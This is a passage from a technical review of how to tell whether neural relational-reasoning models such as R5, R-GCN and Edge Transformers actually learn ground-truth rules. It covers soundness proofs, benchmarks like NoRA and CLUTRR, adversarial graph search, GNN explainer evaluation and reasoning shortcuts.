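Together with the accuracies from the same experiment, this ratio limits how common correct-but-unmatched predictions can be. Such a prediction has to be among the queries that R5 answered with a named relation other than the target:

| World | No answer | Answered, but not with the target | Accuracy when R5 answers |
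|---|---|---|---|
| World 32 | 8.5% | 1.6% | 98.3% |
| Re 1 | 26.0% | 15.0% | 79.7% |
| Re 2 | 43.4% | 12.6% | 77.7% |

World 32 has 1,000 test queries, and at most about 16 of them can have a correct prediction that doesn't match the label. R5 loses about five times as many points there by failing to answer. Correct predictions that don't match the label could make up as much as 15.0% of the queries in Re 1 and 12.6% in Re 2, so checking the derivable sets might change those results noticeably. In all three worlds, underivable targets may also be common among the queries that R5 left unanswered.

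Lu and colleagues used R-GCN to answer the queries that R5 couldn't. It matched the target on about 56% of these queries in World 32, compared with 59.6% of all queries, and on about 19% in Re 1, compared with 25.0%. In Re 2, it did better on the queries R5 couldn't answer (about 49%) than on the test set as a whole (37.1%).

The combined accuracy no longer measures how well R5's rules answer the queries. In Re 2, R-GCN supplied about a third of the combined system's correct answers, all without a derivation. A clear report would separately give the accuracy of R5's own answers, the invalid ratio and the accuracy of the fallback.

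It would also separate R5's two ways of failing to answer. If the memory has no rule for a pair, the reduction stops before reaching a result. If the reduction ends in an invented relation, R5 may have merged the path correctly without having learned the name of the resulting relation. A researcher could check this by collecting all the training queries that end in the same invented relation and seeing whether they share one target.

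## Can a model score well without having learned the rules?

A model can score well without having learned the rules, even when the rules are very simple. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained graph networks on data in which known rules had generated many of the facts. The best accuracy was 99.66%, but they proved that no rule was sound for these networks. R5 had the opposite problem in World 2, where it recovered every rule but got a quarter of the queries wrong.

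Such a proof is not possible for most networks, but researchers can still test them on harder cases that a model is unlikely to solve without the rules. Failing these cases can show that a high score was misleading, but it seldom shows which rule is missing.

### Networks with no sound rules

The networks in this study are versions of R-GCN, the graph network that Lu and colleagues used to answer queries that R5 could not. Each position in a node's vector is called a channel. In the last layer, each channel stands for one thing the network can predict, and the network predicts it when the channel's value reaches a threshold. A node v is updated by

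v_ℓ = σ(b_ℓ + A_ℓ v_{ℓ−1} + Σ_c B_ℓ^c Σ_u u_{ℓ−1}),

where c runs over the types of edge, and u runs over the nodes that an edge of type c joins to v. A, B and b are trained weights, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights in A and B can be negative, so a new fact can lower a channel's value and cancel a prediction.

Morris and colleagues sort the final channels by how their values can change when the graph gains facts:

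- A stable channel never changes.
- An increasing channel can rise but never fall.
- An unbounded channel can always fall below the threshold if the graph gains enough facts of a certain kind.

The weights determine each channel's class. For example, a channel is increasing if it depends only on other increasing channels through positive weights. For stable and increasing channels, a researcher can check a rule by running the network on the rule's body, as with monotonic networks.

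No rule that predicts an unbounded channel can be sound. The proof starts with a graph containing only the rule's body, in which the rule draws its conclusion about some node a. It then attaches a new node b to a, and attaches d further nodes to b, all with the same properties. In a network with two layers, channel p is unbounded if some list of properties y (written as zeros and ones) and some edge types c1 and c2 satisfy

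(B₂^{c2} · σ(B₁^{c1} y))[p] < 0.

Once d is large enough, each further node attached to b changes channel p at node a by this negative number. If the number is −0.02 and the channel's value is 4, attaching another 176 nodes brings the value below a threshold of 0.5. The network then stops making the prediction, but the conclusion still follows from the rule because the rule's body is still in the graph. The same construction works for every rule about that channel.

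Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of properties and edge types per network, because there are usually too many to try them all. A single negative result proves that a channel is unbounded, but the channel may still be unbounded if the search finds none.

#### Data with planted rules

Much of the data came from LogInfer, a 2023 framework that applies rules of a chosen form to facts from Freebase or WordNet and adds the conclusions. The study used four forms:

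| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | S(x, y) ← R(x, y) |
| Symmetry | R(y, x) ← R(x, y) |
| Cup | P(x, y) ← R(x, y), S(y, z), T(w, x) |
| Non-monotonic hierarchy | T(x, y) ← R(x, y), not S(y, z) |

The last form is not an ordinary if-then rule, because adding an S fact can cancel its conclusion. Morris and colleagues also made a version of the hierarchy data, called super-hierarchy, that includes many more conclusions of the planted rules, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.

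They compared the standard R-GCN with a version in which training set every negative weight to zero. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | R-GCN accuracy | Planted rules sound for R-GCN | Accuracy without negative weights | Planted rules sound without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
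| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.2% | 0% | 97.5% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.9% | 0% | 99.67% | 52% |

Every channel of every standard R-GCN was unbounded, so these networks had no sound rules, planted or otherwise. On the WordNet super-hierarchy data, their accuracy differed by only 0.01 percentage points from that of the networks without negative weights, which had nearly all the planted rules. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the rules when comparing the networks without negative weights across datasets. They scored 99.67% on both super-hierarchy datasets, but 98% of the planted rules were sound on one and 52% on the other.

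The standard networks fitted the training data more closely in all six cases but were less accurate on the test data in five. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the restriction on the weights, which suits data made from ordinary rules.

#### Accuracy against sound rules

The restriction becomes a disadvantage when the data also contain non-monotonic rules, which a network without negative weights cannot represent. Morris and colleagues therefore tried intermediate versions. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero, removing just enough of them for more than 0%, 25% or 50% of the output channels to become stable or increasing. On WordNet data with both kinds of rule, accuracy fell as more of the ordinary planted rules became sound:

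| Network | Hierarchy and non-monotonic: accuracy | Ordinary planted rules sound | Cup and non-monotonic: accuracy | Ordinary planted rules sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| More than 0% of channels | 79.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 71.2% | 10% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 66.8% | 34% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% | 62.7% | 50% |

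Part of this loss comes from the non-monotonic rules. On the cup data, the network without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its positive predictions were right. It had apparently learned the non-monotonic rules without their "not" conditions.

Learning sound rules lowered accuracy when the data required exceptions, but not on two benchmarks without planted rules. Removing negative weights raised test accuracy from 60.4% to 91.9% on one drawn from NELL and from 94.0% to 95.2% on one drawn from WordNet, and both networks gained hundreds or thousands of sound rules. The validation data gave little guidance for choosing the prediction threshold, which may explain the standard network's poor result on NELL.

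A large count of sound rules can also be misleading. On the WordNet hierarchy data, the network without negative weights had 31 sound rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. Adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule, so many of the 3,095 are probably longer versions of the 31.

#### How strict is this test?

A rule is sound only if it holds on every possible graph, including one where hundreds of unusual nodes surround a single entity. A network could follow a planted rule on every graph of ordinary size and still fail this requirement because of one slightly negative weight. The proof shows that adding some number of facts cancels the prediction, but that number may be very large. The result therefore excludes sound rules in these networks, but they may still have learned rules that hold on most realistic graphs. Morris and colleagues leave weaker definitions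 of soundness to future work.

The proof also assumes that the network adds up the values of neighbouring nodes, so it does not cover the original R-GCN when it divides by the number of neighbours. These experiments do not test the composition rules of CLUTRR and GraphLog, which these networks cannot learn for the same reason that the monotonic networks of Tena Cucala and colleagues cannot.

### Accurate formulas that are wrong

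Two rule learners published in May 2026 produce rules that can be compared with the ground truth. One of them, Phua's, is a foundation model trained once on millions of random formulas. Given a table of examples for a new task, it writes a formula without further training. These formulas are propositional, so they contain only yes-or-no properties, not relations or paths.

The rate of logical matches in Phua's tests fell from 99.5% to 24.0% as the formulas grew, while accuracy stayed between 85% and 100%. Extra clauses lowered the match rate more than extra conditions did. The rate was 81.7% for a single clause with three conditions, but 34.2% for four alternative clauses with one condition each.

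A short calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the true formula has four clauses with three conditions each, all about different properties, and each property holds with probability 1/2. The model finds three clauses and misses the fourth. It then errs only when the fourth clause is true and the other three are false, which has a probability of

1/8 × (7/8)³ ≈ 0.084.

The formula is wrong, but its accuracy is about 92%. Missing one of four single-condition clauses causes even fewer errors. Each clause is true half the time, but leaving one out changes the answer only when that clause is true and the other three are false, so the error rate is 1/2 × (1/2)³, or about 6%.

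The examples may also be too few to identify the formula. Twelve properties have 4,096 possible combinations, but each of Phua's training tasks contains only 24 to 48 examples, which several non-equivalent formulas can fit perfectly. If the test tasks were similarly small, probably no learner could have identified some of the formulas the model missed, so the 24% does not measure the model's ability alone.

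The other system, ANDRE, learns for each possible condition whether to include it, negate it or leave it out. Its synthetic tests are propositional too, although the inputs are probabilities instead of plain yes-or-no values. The simplest target, R1, is "b1 and not b9", and the most complex ones have three alternative clauses. *ANDRE* reports accuracy beside success at extracting the rule, both for ANDRE and for an earlier neural rule learner called DFORL. A selection shows how weakly the two are related:

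| System | Target | Samples | Wrong labels | Test accuracy | Rule recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFORL | R1 | 50 | None | 0.84 | No |
| DFORL | R1 | 200 | None | 0.84 | Yes |
| ANDRE | R2 | 50 | None | 0.88 | No |
| ANDRE | R4 | 200 | 25% | 0.71 | Yes |
| ANDRE | R6 | 1,000 | 5% | 0.82 | Yes |
| ANDRE | R6 | 1,000 | 20% | 0.71 | No |

Wrong labels explain some of this. If a quarter of the test labels are also wrong, the true rule scores only about 0.75, so ANDRE's 0.71 on R4 is close to the best possible result. With 20% wrong labels, the true rule would score 0.80, and the same 0.71 would leave more room for a mistake in the rule. However, comparing accuracy with this limit does not always show whether a model recovered the rule. On R6 with 5% wrong labels, ANDRE recovered the rule although its accuracy was 13 points below the limit, perhaps because it handled probabilities near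 one half differently from the target.

In the tests without wrong labels, ANDRE recovered the rule in 11 of 14 settings and DFORL in 2. Both systems usually needed more samples to recover a rule than to reach respectable accuracy.

ANDRE's results on real facts contain a more extreme case, in a task of learning when one place is located in another. ANDRE found the sensible rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, which had a validation accuracy of 99.30%. It also found the rule that two places with a common neighbour are located in each other, which scored 99.28%. Four other rules had exactly the same score. Like Herbrand accuracy, validation accuracy is high here even for useless rules, because most pairs of places are not inside one another.

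### Off-path reasoning in NoRA

Researchers can test whether a model is missing rules, without extracting any from it, by choosing queries on which the likely shortcuts fail. CLUTRR and GraphLog use longer paths for this, and NoRA uses off-path facts.

In the main example of *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, a model has to work out that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt. This requires a fact about Wes, who is not on any path between Ann and Todd. A story could state, for instance, that Ann is Kim's sister, Kim is Todd's parent, and Kim is Wes's mother. The path from Ann through Kim to Todd shows only that Ann is Todd's aunt. The fact about Wes shows that Kim is a woman, which makes Ann a maternal aunt.

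The off-path edge count is the number of edges in a derivation that are not on any path between the two queried entities. It is 1 in this story because the only such edge is the one between Kim and Wes. If a query has several answers, or if ambiguous facts allow several situations, the benchmark uses the highest count among the shortest derivations.

NoRA's generator adds random facts to a story one at a time and discards any that would cause a contradiction. A logic program then derives everything that follows from the facts, using 194 if-then rules and 90 constraints. The stories have 20 to 50 people and places and 30 to 75 facts. The off-path edge count is at most 2 in the training cases and at least 3 in the off-path test cases.

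#### Results of trained networks

The networks had to learn the rules from examples. The table shows exact-match accuracy and, for the off-path cases, a more lenient score that gives partial credit for predicting some of the right relations. This score is the average F1 across relations, weighted by how common each relation is.

| Network | Ordinary test cases | Off-path cases | Off-path cases, partial credit |
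|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, one relation per pair as input | 88.5% | 6.0% | 0.41 |
| Edge Transformer, several relations per pair | 90.0% | 3.7% | 0.50 |
| Relation-aware transformer, several relations per pair | 90.0% | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| NBFNet | 57.6% | 0.9% | 0.23 |
| EpiGNN | 52.0% | 0.9% | 0.19 |
| R-GCN | 34.7% | 3.2% | 0.29 |

The Edge Transformers solved about nine out of ten ordinary cases but almost never gave a complete answer when more off-path facts were necessary. They still got partial credit for finding some of the right relations, perhaps by applying path rules correctly.

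Random generation also makes it hard to isolate one kind of difficulty. Problems with many inference steps tend to need few off-path edges, so they can be easier than they look. R-GCN was right on 67.2% of the cases with more than six steps, nearly twice its accuracy on ordinary cases. The Edge Transformers' accuracy barely changed between 7 and 12 steps. But among problems that were alike in other respects, the accuracy of the version with several relations per pair fell from above 80% at four steps to between 20% and 60% at six.

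#### Shortcuts in ambiguous stories

NoRA's ambiguous facts were meant to be another source of difficulty, but most of the networks coped with them surprisingly well. One example shows why. Rob is a colleague of either Sean or Shah, and Shah is underage. Since NoRA forbids underage people from being colleagues, Rob's colleague must be Sean. The benchmark derives two queries from this story:

- **How is Rob related to Daisy?** The story gives enough information about Rob and Daisy to establish that he is her brother. A model can ignore his colleagues altogether.
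- **Where does Rob live?** Colleagues live in the same place, so Rob lives where Sean lives. A model has to rule out Shah to be sure of this.

Both queries are equally ambiguous by the benchmark's measure, but only the second requires the constraint about underage people. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* separated these two kinds of query in a test set of 6,452 ambiguous cases. Solving 390 of them, about 6%, required excluding some possibility. The Edge Transformer was right on 51% of these and on 81% of the rest. A single accuracy figure for the whole set would hide most of this difference.

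The 51% may also include lucky guesses. A model that ignores the constraint and picks between two possible places, one of which is correct, will be right about half the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned to apply constraints.

#### Could the networks have learned the rules?

A model's failure on hard cases is less informative if the training data never showed the necessary rules. NoRA v1.1, the second version of the benchmark, removes this doubt by building each hard test case from training cases. For instance, one training story states that Ty is Joe's maternal grandmother, and another contains facts from which such a relationship follows. The generator matches the names, then replaces the statement in the first story with the facts from the second. Combining two cases with an off-path edge count of 2 in this way can produce one with a count of 4.

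A model can solve the combined case by reusing what it learned from the two training cases. The networks still did badly as the number of off-path edges rose, so missing information in the training data cannot be the main explanation.

How a model fails also depends on the rules. The researchers built another world with 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases. There, a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects, and the fact about side effects is off the path. The Edge Transformer with one relation per pair fell from 83.8% on ordinary cases to 49.5% on off-path cases. One version of EpiGNN, which had almost completely failed on NoRA's off-path cases, scored 77.2% on them here, slightly more than its 71.4% on ordinary cases. The researchers suggest that this version does well because it takes a minimum over the evidence from different paths, which happens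 to suit this world. The test evidently measures how well a network suits a particular set of rules, as well as its general ability to reason off the path.

### Searching for graphs that defeat a model

Building NoRA required deciding in advance what would be difficult. *Project Auto-World* (June 2026) instead used language models to search for graphs on which a trained Edge Transformer fails. All the graphs have at most eight entities, so large size cannot explain the failures. The main experiments use the rules of NoRA v1.1.

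The search looks for a priority function, a short program that decides which edge to add to a growing graph:

1. A language model writes a priority function.
2. A sampler builds graphs by repeatedly proposing random edges and adding the one that the function ranks highest. The graph must not violate any constraint.
3. The Edge Transformer answers every query about these graphs. The function's fitness is 1 minus the average, over graphs, of the lowest probability that the network gives to any correct relation.
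4. The language model receives two of the better functions and writes a new one.

After a fixed number of cycles, the researchers add the new graphs to the training data, retrain the network and start another round. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6, in a dialogue, to write samplers without this search.

#### High scores that do not transfer

For the cross-evaluation, the researchers trained a separate Edge Transformer on the graphs from each sampler and tested it on graphs from all of them. The rules were the same every time. The results for the five Claude samplers were:

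| Sampler used for training | Accuracy on the same sampler | Best accuracy on another sampler | Worst accuracy on another sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of several strategies | 92% | 59% | 2% |
| Small patterns that trigger particular rules | 96% | 58% | 19% |
| Graphs built backwards from a long derivation | 99% | 13% | 4% |
| Graphs grown from a married couple | 96% | 34% | 5% |
| Family templates | 98% | 26% | 1% |

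Of the results in this section, these show most clearly that a high test score can come from something other than the full set of rules. A network that had learned all the rules and could combine them would do well on every sampler, but the network trained on family templates was right on 98% of new graphs from the same sampler and on 1–26% of graphs from the others.

The comparison does not establish why the networks failed. A sampler that starts from family templates may never produce a graph that requires some of the rules, and no network could learn those rules from that sampler's data. Unlike NoRA v1.1, the cross-evaluation does not guarantee that the training cases contain everything the test requires. Networks trained on data from the sampler built from small patterns transferred best overall, perhaps because that data covered a wider range of rules.

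The samplers from four separate evolutionary searches resembled one another. Networks trained on graphs from one of these samplers were right on 50–68% of the graphs from all four, but on only 15–36% of the graphs from the Claude samplers. The searches had apparently all found similar weaknesses and missed others.

#### The effect of retraining

Training on a mixture of sources made the network much more robust. The researchers trained a network called SUPERET on 1,300 examples from each of 13 sources, including all nine samplers and the harder parts of NoRA v1.1. They then repeated the evolutionary search against SUPERET, retraining it after each round. The final version was right on 86–87% of the graphs from the four earlier searches and on 70% of those from the search against SUPERET.

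*Project Auto-World* describes the four test searches as distinct from those that supplied SUPERET's training data. However, their reported figures are identical to those in the first cross-evaluation, whose samplers did supply that data. The 86–87% may therefore partly reflect similarity between the test and training graphs.

A different search produced graphs that were harder for the networks. A coding agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.6, revised a priority function over 20 rounds and could run its own analyses between attempts. Networks trained on graphs from the evolutionary samplers were right on only 3–4% of the agent's graphs, while the final version of SUPERET was right on 57%. A network trained on graphs from the agent's earlier rounds was right on 15% of the graphs from its last round and did poorly everywhere else. The researchers suspect that the agent's graphs were too alike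 for a network to learn the rules from them.

Retraining therefore fixed many of the failures that one search had found, but a different kind of search still found new ones. The improved scores on the first set of graphs would not have revealed these failures.

#### Difficulty outside the known measures

To see whether the searches had found new kinds of difficulty, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which queries a network would get wrong. It knew only the number of inference steps, the off-path edge count and the ratio of steps to entities. They then computed

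unexplained difficulty = L_model / L_null,

where L_model is the log-likelihood of the actual results under the classifier, and L_null is the log-likelihood under a constant guess equal to the network's overall accuracy. A value of 1 means that the three measures do not help to predict failures, and 0 means that they predict them perfectly.

For a network trained on NoRA v1.1, the value was 0.51 on the benchmark's own off-path cases, 0.59 on graphs from an evolutionary search and 0.76 on the coding agent's graphs. So the searches found problems that the established measures explain less well.

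One such problem has only five entities. The answer is that one person is another's grandfather, and deriving this requires first inferring that somebody in the graph is female. This inferred fact is off the path, but the off-path edge count is 0 because it includes only stated facts. Every network in that part of the analysis got the query wrong. Counting inferred off-path facts as well reduced the unexplained difficulty, so other problems had this feature too.

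### Tracing a failure to a missing rule

If the labels are right, a wrong answer proves that a model does not apply the full set of rules correctly to that graph, but it doesn't show which rule, if any, is missing. The model may have every rule but fail to use one rule's conclusion in the next step, as the classifiers of Cagiano and colleagues suggest. It may also lack any of the rules that the derivation needs.

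A network could give the same wrong answer to the grandfather query for any of three reasons: it never learned how to infer that someone is female, it never learned the rule that uses this fact, or it cannot do the two steps in sequence.

A researcher could narrow this down by adding the intermediate conclusions to the graph one at a time, which doesn't change the right answer because they already follow from the facts. If the network succeeds once the graph states that the person is female, it can use that fact but could not derive it in the original graph. The researcher could then test that derivation in the smallest graph that contains the necessary facts. Failure would suggest that the network has not learned the rule for that derivation, while success would suggest that it has learned the rule but cannot apply it in a larger derivation.

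Even this test can mislead, because an added fact may create a new shortcut. It is better to repeat the test on many graphs that need the same rule but otherwise differ. Comparing failures and successes across a test set can also suggest which rule to examine first, though rules that usually occur together will be hard to tell apart.

The proof about R-GCN raises a different difficulty, because an unbounded channel means that every rule predicting the corresponding relation has an exception, which gives no reason to single out any one rule. To find out which rules the network approximately follows, a researcher would have to measure how often each one holds on graphs of realistic size.

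## What does a match with the ground truth show about the model's reasoning?

The rules extracted from a model can exactly match the rules that generated the benchmark without the model reasoning by them. To show that the model does reason by them, the extracted rules must also produce its predictions, and their symbols must stand for the same relations in the model as in the benchmark. What the match shows about learning depends on how much of the match the architecture and the training data supplied.

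### Explanations that a network does not use

Researchers who study graph neural networks have debated a similar inference for several years. Tools called explainers take a trained network and one of its predictions, and highlight the part of the graph that supposedly led to that prediction. To test an explainer, researchers often build graphs that contain a planted pattern that determines the right label, such as a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). They call this pattern the ground-truth explanation and score the explainer highly if it highlights the whole house.

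Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, object that nobody can be sure the network used the planted pattern. If that pattern is a house, and houses are the only source of triangles in the data, a network can get every label right by detecting triangles. Scoring explanations against the planted house would then penalize an explainer that correctly highlights only the triangle and give a perfect score to one that wrongly highlights the whole house.

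Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, write that a graph may contain several patterns that each justify the label, and the network may have learned only one of them. A weak network may rely on something else. In some benchmarks, even highlighting parts of the graph at random recovers the planted pattern.

A network can also answer correctly without detecting the pattern that defines the answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), summarizing earlier work by Faber and colleagues, describes how this can happen when a network has to tell pattern A from pattern B. The network can detect only B and answer "A" whenever it doesn't detect B. No explainer can then find pattern A in the network's reasoning, because the network never uses it.

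The same thing can happen when a researcher extracts composition rules by querying a model. Suppose a network trained on CLUTRR answers "grandson" by default when it recognises no other pattern. It gives the right answer for the path (son, son), so the researcher records the ground-truth rule grandson ← (son, son), even though the network never combined the two relations. Rule recall would count this as a success, but rule precision might reveal the problem, because the network would also answer "grandson" for pairs that have no rule.

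Networks with built-in explanations can have the same problem. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check which node was selected. The network is always right, but its explanation is a node that has nothing to do with the task.

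Azzolin and colleagues proved that several published designs can reach the best possible accuracy with such explanations. They also trained networks whose explanations closely matched the human-defined ground truth, even though the networks relied on information outside those explanations. An explanation can therefore match the ground truth and still leave out part of what the network uses.

#### Replies to the criticism

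One reply is to build better datasets. Agarwal and colleagues wrote a generator meant to avoid redundant and trivial explanations. When several explanations are valid, their score uses the one that best matches the explainer's output. Such datasets make it harder for a network to succeed with an unintended pattern, but the ground truth still describes the data, not the network. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested ten explainers on eight types of network. It also relied on synthetic data, but still recommends checking such benchmarks for shortcuts.

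Another reply is to test the network directly by deleting the edges that an explainer highlights, or all the others, and seeing whether the prediction changes. But the remaining graph may look unlike anything in the training data, which can make the result misleading. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) scored the ground-truth explanations themselves with a standard test that keeps only the highlighted edges. These explanations scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on all but one of the datasets with known explanations. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the reversed explanations, which rank the irrelevant edges highest, scored best.

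Such a result could mean that the networks used other evidence, or only that the incomplete graphs confused them. Amara and colleagues therefore remove a share t of the highlighted edges from the training and test graphs, continue training the network on the reduced graphs, and compute

GInX(t) = 1 − (test accuracy after removing the share t).

A high score is good evidence that an accurate network needed the removed edges, because further training did not make up for their loss. A low score shows that the network can learn to do without these edges, but the original network may still have used them.

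Extracting rules with two-edge queries has the same weakness, because a graph with only three nodes may be unlike any training graph. A researcher could embed the two edges in graphs that resemble the training data and check whether the extracted rule stays the same.

A third reply is to use networks whose reasoning is already known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects a specific chemical pattern. If an explainer highlights something else, the explainer must be wrong. One of these networks reliably detects its pattern, but Integrated Gradients, a popular explainer, spreads the credit for its prediction across the whole molecule.

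The same idea would work for rule extraction. A researcher could set DRUM's weights to encode a known list of rules, including a false one, and check whether the extraction procedure returns exactly that list. A procedure that dropped the false rule would make a trained model look closer to the ground truth than it is.

### What the architecture contributes

R5 can store only rules with two relations in the body and one in the head. It discards the entities before it starts merging, so it cannot learn that a rule holds for some people but not others. It also cannot represent a count, an exception or a condition on a person who is not on the path. Its list will contain only composition rules, whatever the training data are like. R5's design therefore explains why its rules have the same form as GraphLog's.

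The design does not determine which rules are on the list. If R5's memory paired every body with a random head, it would have the right head for only about one of a world's 20 ground-truth bodies. R5 recovered more than 19 on average, so nearly all the matches must have come from training.

Lu and colleagues' experiments show that R5 can find the right composition rules when it is restricted to rules of that form, but not that a network without the restriction would arrive at composition rules. A transformer has no built-in table of rules, so if a reliable extraction method found the same rules in one, that would be stronger evidence about what training produces.

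A researcher could also train R5 on data that do not follow composition rules, such as data where the target is whichever relation occurs most often on the path. R5 would still produce a list of composition rules, though they should fail on many long paths. A list that looks like logical rules is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the data follow such rules.

### What two-relation samples contribute

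Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the ground-truth rules "can be naturally collected" from two-relation samples. A simple lookup program could do this without a neural network. It would record the pair of relations and the target in every two-relation sample, then keep the most frequent target for each pair.

On CLUTRR, this program would find all 62 rules, as Mohsenvand's block did from the same kind of sample. On GraphLog, some labels are wrong, but counting can correct many of them. Suppose each ground-truth body occurs in 11 samples and 30% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the right target has a majority with a probability of about 0.92, so the program would recover about 18 of the 20 rules. This calculation is only an illustration. In the real data, samples from the same pair of entities share a label, so errors can come in groups.

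High rule recall does not show that a model discovered hidden rules if a program that counts examples would have done as well. R5's recall of 0.70 in Re 2, which has no two-relation samples, is better evidence of discovery than its full recall in several ordinary worlds.

The lookup argument applies to how a model acquired its rules, not to how it uses them. A model can obtain a composition table by simple counting and still apply it step by step to paths that were not in its training data.

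The lookup program, combined with a search over all merging orders, would also provide a baseline for accuracy. In World 2, training R5's network to choose the merging order raised R5's accuracy without adding any ground-truth rules. If the program with this search did as well as the trained R5, the network would have saved computation without improving the answers. If the program did worse, the network must have learned something not in the list of rules, such as which of several derivable relations the benchmark tends to record.

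### Right rules with changed symbols

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model reaches the right predictions by applying its rules to the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A neural network detects concepts in a camera image, and a fixed rule requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops when it should. The rule and every prediction are correct, but the symbol "red light" has the wrong meaning.

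The error matters when the rules change. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The network has misclassified a pedestrian as a red light, so the system detects no pedestrians and the car drives on.

#### A reading layer that changed the relations

Mohsenvand found a reasoning shortcut in the attention layer's experiments on CLUTRR's text. A frozen language model reads the story, and the block combines the relations with a table of rules. The simplest version uses the relations the language model names, each with a probability. A relation with probability p gets a score of −log p. A derivation's score is the sum of its facts' scores, and the answer is the relation whose derivation has the lowest score. Two facts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore have the same score as a single fact with a probability of 0.72.

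In another version, a small reading layer with 75,285 weights converts the language model's internal state into scores for the 20 relations and for "nothing stated". Mohsenvand first trained this layer to imitate the language model's own reading, then trained it further using only the answers to the training stories. The rule table that the block had learned from the language model's own reading stayed fixed.

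| | Language model's own reading | Trained reading layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated relations named correctly | 88.6% | 76.5–79.1% |
| Test stories answered correctly, after training on 2 to 4 relations | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Test stories answered correctly, after training on 2 and 3 relations | 60.6% | 66.6% |

The trained layer named fewer stated relations correctly but gave more right answers. For its own codes, it used some relation names that no story contains, and the rule table combined these codes into the right answers. When Mohsenvand trained a new rule table on this layer's output, the table had 80 to 113 rules, of which 58 to 62 were true.

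Testing on longer stories did not expose the shortcut. On stories with ten relations, the trained layer raised accuracy from 51% to 56% with one training set and from 48% to 55% with the other. Accuracy on longer paths is usually a strict test of whether a model can combine rules, but here the codes still worked because the same table combined them. To detect the shortcut, Mohsenvand had to compare the named relations with those the stories state.

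#### Why the rules allow it

CLUTRR's rules allow such changes because many of them give the same result for two different relations. In the story of Jason and his wife Ruth, Ruth's daughter Stephanie is Jason's daughter. The benchmark also has a rule that a husband's daughter is one's own daughter, so the model still gets the right answer about Stephanie if its reading layer mistakes "wife" for "husband".

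The gender of the answer depends on the last person in the path, so a layer can often get the gender of the people in between wrong without changing the answer. One exception is the rule for a child's spouse. If Ann's son is Tom and Tom's wife is Eve, Eve is Ann's daughter-in-law. CLUTRR has no rule for a son's husband, so misreading "wife" as "husband" would leave this query without an answer. Training on enough such stories would penalise that mistake.

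*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. In one of its examples, a model can swap the symbols for 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint in an addition problem. The swap is consistent with 1 + 2 = 3, for instance, but would violate 1 + 1 = 2. The paper proves that ruling out all swaps of two symbols is necessary to prevent shortcuts but not always sufficient.

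*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that two shortcuts are the same error under different names if a renaming that preserves all the rules turns one into the other. It also examines when such renamings account for all of a system's shortcuts, since they may leave some unexplained.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts during training. On CLUTRR, one could train the reading layer on the stated relations as well as the final answers, because the benchmark supplies each story's graph. Such labels are often unavailable elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues also discuss training on several tasks that use the same concepts, but they consider it an open problem to find an effective remedy that avoids costly labelling.

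When a model receives the graph, reasoning shortcuts are not a concern for the stated relations. R5, for example, receives "father" as the benchmark's own label, so the label cannot take on a different meaning in the model. A match between rule lists is therefore easier to interpret for models with graph input than for models that read text.

### Models that execute their rule list

When R5 and Mohsenvand's block receive graphs, they can make an inference only by looking up a rule, so their lists of rules are part of the computation. The objection that an explanation may have nothing to do with the prediction therefore mostly does not apply to them. If Mohsenvand's table contains exactly the 62 ground-truth rules, every relation that the block derives from a CLUTRR graph follows from those rules.

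This is less clear for R5, because its agent chooses which relations to merge. When the memory supports several answers to a query, as with the earlier GraphLog query whose target was r_5, those choices determine which answer R5 gives.

This makes something like the code in Azzolin and colleagues' example possible. The agent receives statistics about the paths, such as how often each pair of relations occurs. If these statistics help to predict the target, the agent could learn to prefer merges that lead to it. With many false rules in the memory, it might be able to reach several relations from the same path. The trace would show a valid sequence of stored rules even though the statistics had determined the answer.

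There is no evidence that R5 does this to any large extent. To measure how often it could, a program could apply R5's own memory to each test query in every possible order and record all the relations it derives. If a query usually yields only one relation, the agent can affect the answer only by failing to reach it. If queries often yield several, the list of rules explains which answers were possible but not why R5 chose one of them.

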